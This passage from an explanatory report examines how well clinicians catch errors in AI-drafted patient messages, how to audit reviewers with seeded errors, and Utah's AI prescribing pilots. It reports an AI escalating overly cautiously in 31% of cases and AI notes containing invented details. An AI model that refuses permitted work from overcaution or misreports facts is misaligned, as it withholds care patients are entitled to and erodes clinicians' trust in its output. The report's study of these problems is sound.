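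Fifty-one messages are also far too few to rule out rare dangers. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, a clinic would have to check about 3,000 typical drafts against the chart and find no dangerous ones.

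## How many errors reviewers catch

In the three studies that allow a count, clinicians caught between a third and just over half of the errors in machine-written text. The rate depended heavily on the kind of error. In one hospital, doctors removed most of the unsupported statements an AI had added but missed most of the abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly.

### Four faulty drafts

The study that most closely resembles a patient portal queue is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and send. Four of the drafts were faulty. The physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Without that physician, the average detection rate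 would fall from about 33% to about 30%.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the misspelling, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis error.

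Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. If a clinic asks its staff whether the tool is safe, they could give equally reassuring answers while missing most of the errors in the drafts they send to patients.

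The study is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 77%, even if we treat the 80 decisions about faulty drafts as independent. The choice of errors probably matters more than the sample size, because a different set of four errors could have produced a very different miss rate.

The share of faulty drafts was also high, at 22%. Physicians who see a faulty draft every few messages have more reason to stay alert than those who see one a week, so physicians in a real clinic might miss a larger share of errors. On the other hand, no real child was ill, and doctors might read more carefully when they know the family.

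### What review added to g-AMIE

Google's g-AMIE study tested the review of a whole consultation. The software interviews the patient but leaves all individual advice to a physician. Vedadi and colleagues built it from three programs that use Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old. The first program takes a general history, asks questions to test possible diagnoses, and summarizes the conversation for the patient to correct. The second checks every reply and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. The third writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient.

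The reviewing physician uses a single screen, which the team designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. It shows the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note is divided into the patient's account, objective findings, assessment and plan. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

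Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, like g-AMIE, had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians graded the work before and after review.

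The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They accepted the same share from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% from the early-career physicians. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a physician needs for a full text consultation, but this figure is approximate because the consultation time comes from an earlier Google study.

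Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected invented details in g-AMIE's notes. These appeared about as often as misremembered details did in the clinicians' notes, and some could have mattered. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, partly for that reason, rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

But the reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's work rarely improved the diagnosis. Diagnostic quality rose in 4 of 60 scenarios, fell in 13 (21.7%) and stayed the same in 43. The same reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10.

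The graders also thought that reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. A hospital that knew only the acceptance rate could not detect these failures.

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. One is regression towards the mean. G-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians, so reviewers had fewer errors to fix and could more easily make the diagnosis worse. Another is that many edits served purposes the grading didn't capture well, such as adding a warning or sending the patient to more urgent care. Reviewers also shortened g-AMIE's long notes, often by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and they may have been writing for a different reader than the graders had in mind. They had no specific training in the task, and they couldn't question the patient themselves or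 order tests in a health system they knew.

All of this is plausible, and the last two points suggest that review might work better in a real clinic. The first suggests that review might help less as models get stronger, because reviewers will have even less to improve. Google paid for the study and employed its authors. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the study has no detection rate to compare with the 33% from Baltimore and Washington.

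### When the draft supplies the first answer

A nurse who reads that iron tablets explain a patient's dark stools has an explanation before she has thought about what to ask, which psychologists call anchoring. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation of automation bias, which is that people have limited attention and give less of it to a machine they expect to be right.

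Mammography provides a striking example. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

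| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment,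 the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three cases with faulty advice, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each.

Participants could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect help that the group given wrong advice didn't get, rather than harm from being misled.

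In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer each question before they saw the AI's answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the correct answer in 31 of these cases (65%).

The AI also cited sources, and the physicians rated whether these supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. The citations may not have caused this difference, since a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, adding references to drafts may not make reviewers more critical. Explanations may not help either. In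 an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

These physicians had committed to an answer first, which gave them one advantage over a nurse who sees a portal draft alongside the message.

Wrong advice doesn't always mislead people. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Pathologists were misled into adopting the AI's mistake in only 12 readings.

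That is a tenth of the AI's errors, far fewer than expected from the mammogram results. The pathologists may have been surer of their readings than the mammogram readers were, since the grades on the mammogram scale have no sharp boundaries.

Anchoring can also lead doctors to leave in advice that they wouldn't have given themselves but don't think worth changing. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing GPT-4o's drafts. When they could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One surgeon left in advice that patients could wash their hair after a week, although he tells his own patients to wait two, because he thought the draft was "not completely wrong".

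### Omissions, rare faults and tired reviewers

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, points out that a reviewer can find an omission only by recognizing what is absent. Chen and colleagues write that busy clinicians would have to apply some other checklist to find omissions. The Indian surgeons' edits fit this account. In the drafts they edited directly, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. Some of this imbalance arose because the surgeons thought patients wanted shorter answers than the drafts gave.

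Plausible substitutions are also hard to spot. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial in a children's emergency department, where an AI drafted the documents that families took home. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just examined a child will notice a symptom the child never had, but a wrong expansion appears where the reader expects a medical term and may look normal. None of the discrepancies in the final records was serious.

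Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Most of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study were sound, and they write that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", meaning that attention faded (quoted by Medical Economics).

The trials of wrong advice can't show how large this effect would be in a clinic, because they used so many errors. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the cases given to the misled group in Pakistan. The lung study had a more realistic error rate, about 2%, and its pathologists were seldom misled. That is a reason not to assume that reviewers become careless just because errors are rare, although a pathologist examining a slide has more information than a nurse who hasn't opened the chart.

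Fatigue and time pressure seem likely to make reviewers miss more errors. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure, and Biro and colleagues list burnout among the possible causes of the errors their physicians missed. But more time may not be enough to prevent this. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, many times what a portal message gets, and the faulty advice still lowered their scores.

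### Dictated notes and the people who corrected them

Older evidence seems much more encouraging. It comes from notes that doctors dictate and speech recognition software transcribes. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut the share of these notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If reviewers of AI drafts did as well, they would fix about seven in every eight drafts with such errors.

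The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes from two American health systems through each stage of correction. Professional transcriptionists edited the notes first, then the physicians reviewed and signed them.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
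|---|---|---|
| Software's version | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The total fell by 447 errors, and the transcriptionists accounted for 427 of those before a physician saw the note. Transcriptionists edit for a living, and they had a recording to compare with the text. A nurse reviewing a portal draft has no recording. The closest substitute is the chart, which she has to open and interpret.

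The physicians then roughly halved the remaining errors. This is better than the third that Biro's physicians caught, but the physicians here had dictated their own notes and so knew what the text was supposed to contain.

Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left an easily visible row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

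The study therefore supports review by a dedicated checker with a reliable original to check against. It provides much less support for a quick look by a busy clinician before she signs.

### How many harmful replies get through

A clinic can estimate how many harmful drafts will reach patients by multiplying four numbers:

harmful replies sent = drafts × use rate × harmful share × miss rate

Suppose the software writes 1,000 drafts, 7% of them could cause severe harm, and reviewers miss two thirds of those. If clinicians use every draft, about 47 potentially harmful replies reach patients (1,000 × 0.07 × 0.67). If they use a fifth of the drafts, about 9 do.

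These inputs come from different studies, and no single clinic has measured them all. The 7% comes from oncologists' ratings of GPT-4's replies to fictional cancer patients, the two thirds from four faulty drafts in a simulation, and the one fifth from Stanford's pilot. "Harmful" here means a physician saw a risk of severe harm. Many patients who received such a reply would not be harmed, because they would phone anyway or get better on their own.

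Clinicians also don't choose drafts at random, as the calculation assumes they do. At Stanford, the drafts they used contained about 60% fewer errors than the ones they didn't use. If harmful errors followed the same pattern, the 9 replies would fall to about 4. But missed escalations were no rarer in the drafts clinicians used, so the higher figure may be more accurate for the most dangerous errors.

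Better models will lower the share of drafts that are harmful, but they may also make reviewers less careful and more willing to use the drafts. The next table shows how these changes could combine. The figures after the first row are hypothetical.

| Situation | Use rate | Harmful share | Miss rate | Harmful replies per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 7% | 67% | 9 |
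| Drafts twice as safe, reviewers just as careful | 20% | 3.5% | 67% | 5 |
| Drafts twice as safe, reviewers less careful | 20% | 3.5% | 90% | 6 |
| The same, with drafts used three times as often | 60% | 3.5% | 90% | 19 |
| Drafts ten times as safe, all sent unread | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 7 |

Reviewers already miss two thirds of harmful drafts, so if they stopped catching any, the number that get through would be only 1.5 times as high. Cutting the share of drafts that are harmful by more than a third would outweigh that increase. Rising use matters more, because using all the drafts instead of a fifth of them would multiply the number by five. If both happened, the harmful share would have to fall below about 0.9% to keep the number from rising.

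The more careful a clinic's reviewers are, the more sharply the number of harmful drafts getting through would rise if they stopped checking. If they miss 10% of harmful drafts today, ten times as many would get through.

A manager might not notice any of this. Reviewers would correct about 5 harmful drafts out of every 200 used at the starting point, and fewer than 1 in the third row. The whole fall could look like the result of better software, although better software explains only half of it.

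The formula leaves out the replies that clinicians write themselves, some of which are also harmful. When the use rate rises from 20% to 60%, clinicians use 400 more drafts in place of replies they would have written from scratch, and about 13 of those drafts are harmful. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many of the 400 replies written from scratch would have been harmful.

### Is a clinician's vigilance a safeguard?

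In Biro's simulation, physicians missed most of the faulty drafts even though they had nothing to do but review them. This supports Toro-Tobon and colleagues, who call it a "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians will reliably catch errors in AI advice. Regulators and health systems often rely on that assumption when they treat clinician review as the step that makes the advice safe.

Adding a clinician may not improve on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* summarizes three randomized trials of physicians with and without AI assistance. In two of them, assisted physicians did better than unassisted ones, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. Similarly, in the g-AMIE study, editing made 13 diagnoses worse and 4 better. If that pattern held in clinics, review would take time and slightly lower the quality of the diagnosis, although it might still remove invented details.

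Defenders of review can argue that the usual alternative is a reply from an unaided clinician, who also makes mistakes. In the cataract study, other surgeons rated as harmful 14 of the answers written from scratch, 7 of those that surgeons had edited directly and 5 of those they had revised by giving the AI instructions. In the dermatology study, seeing the AI's answer misled physicians in some cases but helped them correct mistakes in many more, and their wrong answers fell from 215 of 736 to 128.

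The edited drafts included fewer harmful answers than the surgeons' own replies. That is a good response to anyone who judges review against a standard of perfection, but it mostly supports the drafts, not the review. Sharma and colleagues didn't have anyone grade the unedited drafts, so the difference may be due more to GPT-4o than to the surgeons' checking. The surgeons' own answers were also about a quarter as long as the edited ones, and a grader may call a short answer harmful because it leaves out a warning that the surgeon would have given in person.

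A tired doctor who forgets to ask about bleeding puts one patient at risk, but a model that tends to leave out the question will do so for similar patients in every clinic that uses it. Reviewers who find omissions hard to spot will tend to miss it in the same cases. Even if the model and doctors have the same average error rate, the risk from the model's errors could therefore be concentrated in a particular group, such as people on blood thinners.

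The other reply is that imperfect review still stops some errors. If clinicians used every draft, catching a third of the harmful ones would keep about 23 of the 70 in our example from reaching patients. In the children's emergency department, doctors removed four fifths of the unsupported additions. Review can also be improved. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points.

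The two sides disagree more about how much to rely on review than about whether to keep it. A clinic can reasonably have a nurse read every draft and still reject software that would be unacceptable if she missed two thirds of the dangerous drafts. On present evidence, it is safer to assume that reviewers will miss that many, unless the clinic has tested its own reviewers and found that they do better.

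## Improving review, auditing it and deciding when to relax it

A clinic can help its reviewers catch more faulty drafts by changing what they see, the order in which they see it and how many drafts they have to review. Much of the evidence for these changes comes from other kinds of medical work, so a clinic should measure its own detection rate before and after each change. It also needs that rate to interpret its audits, because an audit that finds nothing wrong proves little if the auditor overlooks most errors.

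### Six remedies

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chart facts beside the draft | Borrowed from simulated consultations and dictated notes | Building the display |
| Checklist for omissions | Patient messages, but graded by researchers rather than by clinicians clearing a queue | Perhaps 10 seconds per draft |
| Deciding before seeing the draft | Borrowed from dermatology and radiology | Part of the time that drafts save |
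| A second AI that checks the first | Patient messages | False alarms |
| Shorter drafts | Patient messages, but for reading time rather than detection | Safety advice may disappear |
| Fewer drafts per reviewer | Patient messages, but for working time rather than detection | More staff |

A nurse who reads a draft recommending ibuprofen has to remember to open the medication list. If the screen showed "warfarin, 5 mg daily" beside the draft, she would only have to compare two lines. When Google's researchers were designing g-AMIE's review screen, physicians asked to see the original interview. Vedadi and colleagues included the transcript so that reviewers could check the AI's note against it. Every reviewer in that study had the transcript, so the results don't show how much it helped. Better support for showing reviewers the source comes from dictated notes, where transcriptionists who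 could check the text against a recording removed most of the errors.

The software shouldn't let the model choose which facts to display. If the model wrongly attributes the man's dark stools to his iron tablets, it could cite the date he started taking them, and that accurate detail would make the wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. A fixed panel of medications, allergies and recent diagnoses, copied straight from the chart, avoids this problem. The panel should also show which of these the model never received.

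A checklist tells the reviewer what to look for, so unlike a display of facts, it can reveal a question that nobody asked. For a message that mentions a symptom, three questions would cover most of the danger: does the reply ask about warning signs, does it say when to call, and is a written reply fast enough? In one example from the g-AMIE study, the AI's note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. The researchers recorded this fault through a separate item for escalation on their grading form.

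Ohio State physicians graded 201 drafts against a communication framework and found shortcomings in nearly three quarters of them. They weren't rushed, though, and a nurse with 40 messages a day may tick the boxes on a checklist without thinking. At ten seconds per draft, the checklist would also take her nearly seven minutes a day. The clinic can reduce both the careless ticking and the added time by showing the checklist only when a message mentions a symptom or a drug.

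Hiding the draft until the clinician has decided how urgent the message is is meant to prevent anchoring. She reads the patient's message, chooses "call now", "today" or "routine", and only then sees the draft. If she chose "call now" and the draft offers an appointment next week, the software can flag the conflict. The 46 physicians in the dermatology study worked in this order and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI gave a different one. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it is uncertain whether the order helps.

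Deciding before seeing the AI's output may also protect the clinician in court. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment on malpractice claims against radiologists. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

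Using a second AI to check drafts is the remedy with the most direct evidence, and the results are mixed. Stanford's error-checking software caught at most 36 of the 57 drafts in which a physician found errors, or 63%. If reviewers corrected all of those and a third of the rest, they would catch about 75%. That is a best case, because some of the software's flags may have been false alarms and reviewers may stop reading unflagged drafts carefully. If reviewers caught nothing the software missed, and the software found only 30% of the faulty drafts, the clinic would catch slightly fewer than it would with reviewers who catch a third on their own.

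Running the extra software costs little. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, ran four AI tasks on each patient message at Johns Hopkins, including urgency flagging and drafting. Each message took about five seconds and cost at most 4.4 cents, so a clinic with 1,000 messages a day would pay at most $44 a day. The checker is most likely to help if it has information that the drafting model lacked, such as the full medication list. For example, if neither model has a record of a patient's warfarin prescription, both will miss the problem with recommending ibuprofen.

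Shorter drafts give the reviewer less text where an error could be missed. At 240 words a minute, the 169-word average draft from the Boston oncology study takes 42 seconds to read, and a 60-word draft takes 15. Gleason and colleagues also saw long, generic replies that didn't address the patient's concern. But if the prompt only tells the model to be brief, the model may leave out the advice about when to call, and reviewers find omissions hardest to notice. The clinic should tell the model to cut general education first and keep questions and warnings.

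The last remedy, usually the most expensive, is to give each reviewer fewer drafts. Reading a typical message and draft takes about 46 seconds. If checking the chart takes another 30 seconds and writing takes 74, the median among Groningen physicians who kept a draft's text, each reply takes two and a half minutes. At that rate, a reviewer who makes no phone calls can finish 24 replies an hour. A nurse with 60 drafts left at 6 p.m. would need until 8:30 to review them properly.

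The trial in Pakistan suggests that more time may not be enough on its own, but a limit on drafts gives clinicians time for the other remedies. Such a limit may also become legally relevant in Utah, where a draft law of November 24, 2026 defines "meaningful review". According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, a review doesn't count if the clinician is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each output.

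### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

A clinic can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some in the drafts, much as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage.

The number of seeds depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a result with 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

seeds = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

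If the clinic expects reviewers to catch 80% of seeded errors and wants its estimate to be within 10 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62 seeded drafts. If it expects them to catch only a third, it needs about 86. A clinic that reviews 200 drafts a day and seeds an error in one of every 100 would collect 62 results in 31 working days.

That gives one average for all kinds of error, which could hide a serious weakness, such as reviewers catching every absurd dose but missing every unasked question. To get equally precise figures for drafts that contradict the chart and drafts that omit a question, the clinic needs about 62 seeds of each, which would take three months. It should copy the seeds from errors in its own past drafts, because invented errors can easily be too obvious. Two clinicians should also agree beforehand that a careful reviewer could find each error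 using the information on her screen.

Seeding a reply to a real patient is risky even if software blocks the draft from being sent. The nurse might read the wrong dose, believe it and repeat it to the patient on the phone. It is safer to invent the patient as well:

1. The clinic creates a fictional patient with a plausible chart and no working address, phone number or pharmacy.
2. The database marks the draft as a seed. Reviewers can't see the mark, and the sending software refuses anything that carries it. Staff try to send several marked drafts before the test begins, to make sure that the block works.
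3. As soon as the reviewer decides, the software tells her that the patient was fictional and shows her the fault.
4. The clinic plants no seeds while urgent messages are waiting, and the software withdraws any seed that nobody has opened by a set time.
5. Each evening, one named person checks that every seed planted has been caught, blocked or withdrawn. If the numbers don't match, seeding stops until someone finds the missing one.

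Staff should know that the clinic plants errors, but not when. The results are a poor basis for judging individuals. If ten reviewers share 62 planted errors, each gets about six, and a reviewer who normally catches 80% has a one in ten chance of catching three or fewer of six. A manager who disciplined staff on that evidence would mostly punish people for bad luck, and would give them good reason to focus on spotting the fictional patients.

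The clinic can first try out its seeds outside the live health record. Gleason and colleagues built a separate test environment for this kind of experiment, with 6,941 real messages from 497 patient accounts. Their software replaced names and other identifying details, but it also removed some medication names. That would spoil a test of whether reviewers notice warfarin, so the clinic has to check each case after processing. Reviewers in a test environment also know they are being tested, so they will probably do better there than in routine work.

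Seeded errors show how often reviewers miss mistakes but not how often they introduce them. In the g-AMIE study, editing worsened more diagnoses than it improved. The clinic should therefore also have someone compare a sample of edited drafts with the originals.

### Why edit and approval rates can't replace seeds

Health records already log how often clinicians edit drafts, but managers can't rely on that rate to measure how carefully clinicians review them, because an edit may have nothing to do with the error. In Biro's simulation, at least four physicians edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

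Approval rates don't measure how well reviewers catch errors either. Suppose two clinics each review 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and approve 900. Reviewers at the first clinic reject the 100 faulty drafts, while those at the second reject 100 sound drafts because they dislike the tone. Both clinics report 90% approval, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second has a rate of zero.

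A change in either rate is just as hard to interpret unless the manager knows which drafts were faulty, and with seeds she does.

### How much a clean record proves

If physicians review 100 AI replies and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 3%. If a share p of all replies is harmful, the chance of finding none in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

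The rule assumes that the reviewer recognizes every harmful reply. If she doesn't, the limit becomes 3 divided by n times her detection rate:

| Replies reviewed, none found harmful | Upper limit if the reviewer catches everything | Upper limit if she catches a third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be far lower. Finding one harmful reply in 500 would raise the limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

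The count must also be of patients who had an emergency, since those are the only cases in which a service can miss one. In *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design*, Stillson (2026) says that ChatRx, the urgent care service he founded, has missed no emergencies in "thousands of encounters". If that means 3,000 encounters, the rule gives an upper limit of one missed emergency per 1,000 encounters. But if only 1% of them were emergencies, there were 30 emergencies, and the service could be missing up to 10% of them. To know that it missed none, the company would also have to find out what happened to the patients it didn't escalate.

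Checking a small sample of replies is a reasonable way to notice that a system has become much worse, but it finds rare errors slowly. If 0.5% of replies are harmful, a random weekly sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of containing one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). It takes 12 weekly samples to raise that chance to 95%, and in that time a service that sends 500 replies a week would send about 30 harmful ones.

### Utah's two pilots

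Utah is testing how to reduce review in stages through two pilots, under agreements that temporarily exempt a company from certain rules. The AI in both pilots prescribes rather than answers messages, but a clinic might use similar stages for its drafts.

Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026 and covers acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and within 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's account of the pilot's stages. Doctronic's pilot, launched in December 2025, renews existing prescriptions for $4. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), from the Utah office, describes its stages.

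| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient, at least weekly | The next 1,000 patients |
| Sampling | 10% a month, plus every escalation and side effect | 5–10% a month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |
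| Upper limit after a clean first stage | 3% | 1.2% |
| Upper limit after two clean stages | 0.6% | 0.24% |

The upper limits come from the rule of three and assume that the physicians miss nothing. Nolla used two independent physicians, which makes that assumption less unrealistic. If each caught a third of the errors independently of the other, together they would catch 56%.

Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI in 95% of cases, no patient has a serious adverse event and the state approves in writing. The first stage must also last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Requiring state approval is good because it prevents the company from deciding alone that its product is safe. The agreement target is weaker because a disagreement over a harmless preference counts the same as one over a dangerous prescription, and physicians who see the AI's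 choice first are likely to agree with it more often.

Accounts differ on how often prescriptions are sampled in the final stage. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a weekly sample, while ABC News reports that the company promised to sample 10% each month. Sampling 10% weekly finds as many errors as sampling 10% monthly, but sooner. Suppose Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month and 0.5% are faulty. Each month's sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including a faulty one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, which leaves about nine months for sampling. After nine monthly samples, there would still be a 10% chance that physicians had seen none of the more than 20 faulty prescriptions. Nolla's rule that a physician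 reviews every reported side effect could therefore find more problems than the random sample does.

Doctronic's stages are also unclear. The agreement counts the first 250 patients, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that physicians review the first 250 renewals of each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives a similar account. Counting by class is much safer. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would average 1.3 per drug if each renewed one, and physicians would see few or no renewals of the less common drugs. Counting by class would also help explain why, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in November 2026.

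Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the information unnecessary. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate.

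The 97% is less impressive than it seems because the second review apparently covered only renewals that the first physician had not accepted, so it could only raise the score. If two physicians each accepted 91% of renewals at random, 99% of renewals would be accepted by at least one of them. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case by the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug, they might have had no way to know. In May, the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot.

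Physicians thought 31% of the AI's escalations were overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reports, and that seems right while physicians are reviewing every case anyway. According to figures Doctronic gave the state, cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, about a quarter and far below 72%. Perhaps many requests failed before the AI reached a clinical decision, for example because the drug wasn't on the list.

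About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. None of the disagreements between the AI and the clinicians was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

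These results are reassuring about a system in which a clinician authorizes every renewal, but they can't show how the AI performs alone, because it hasn't yet done so. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's suspension, and the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every refill. That addresses the concern about patients in the first stage but not in the third.

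### What a short list of drugs adds

Restricting which drugs the AI can prescribe limits the harm from each error, even if the AI makes just as many. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Nolla may prescribe only acne treatments that patients put on their skin. A badly chosen cream may irritate the skin or delay better treatment, but that is usually much less serious than a wrong dose of warfarin. An upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate, after 500 cases without an error, could therefore be acceptable for the cream but not for warfarin. Doctors generally avoid some acne creams in pregnancy, so the app still has to ask about pregnancy.

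Doctronic's list is much longer and includes drugs for diabetes, asthma and psychiatric conditions. The company left out painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's main restriction is that a clinician must already have chosen the drug and dose. The patient photographs the label or bottle, and the software checks a prescription database for a newer version of the prescription. If the dose has changed, a clinician takes over. This prevents many mistakes about what the patient is supposed to be taking.

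An earlier prescription doesn't show whether a patient should still be taking the drug. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that renewals often need judgment about overdue laboratory tests, new side effects and newly added drugs. The objection is sound, and Doctronic's interview partly addresses it by asking about side effects, other medications and recent tests. But a patient can't report high potassium she doesn't know about, even though it may make a blood pressure drug that was safe last year unsafe now.

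A portal clinic can't copy this protection completely. Doctronic's patients choose a drug before the interview starts, so the subject is set in advance, but a portal message can begin as a refill request and end by reporting dark stools. The clinic can restrict automatic release to replies on a short list of subjects, such as how to prepare for a blood test, but it then has to exclude replies to messages that also mention something else.

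### When to relax review and when to tighten it

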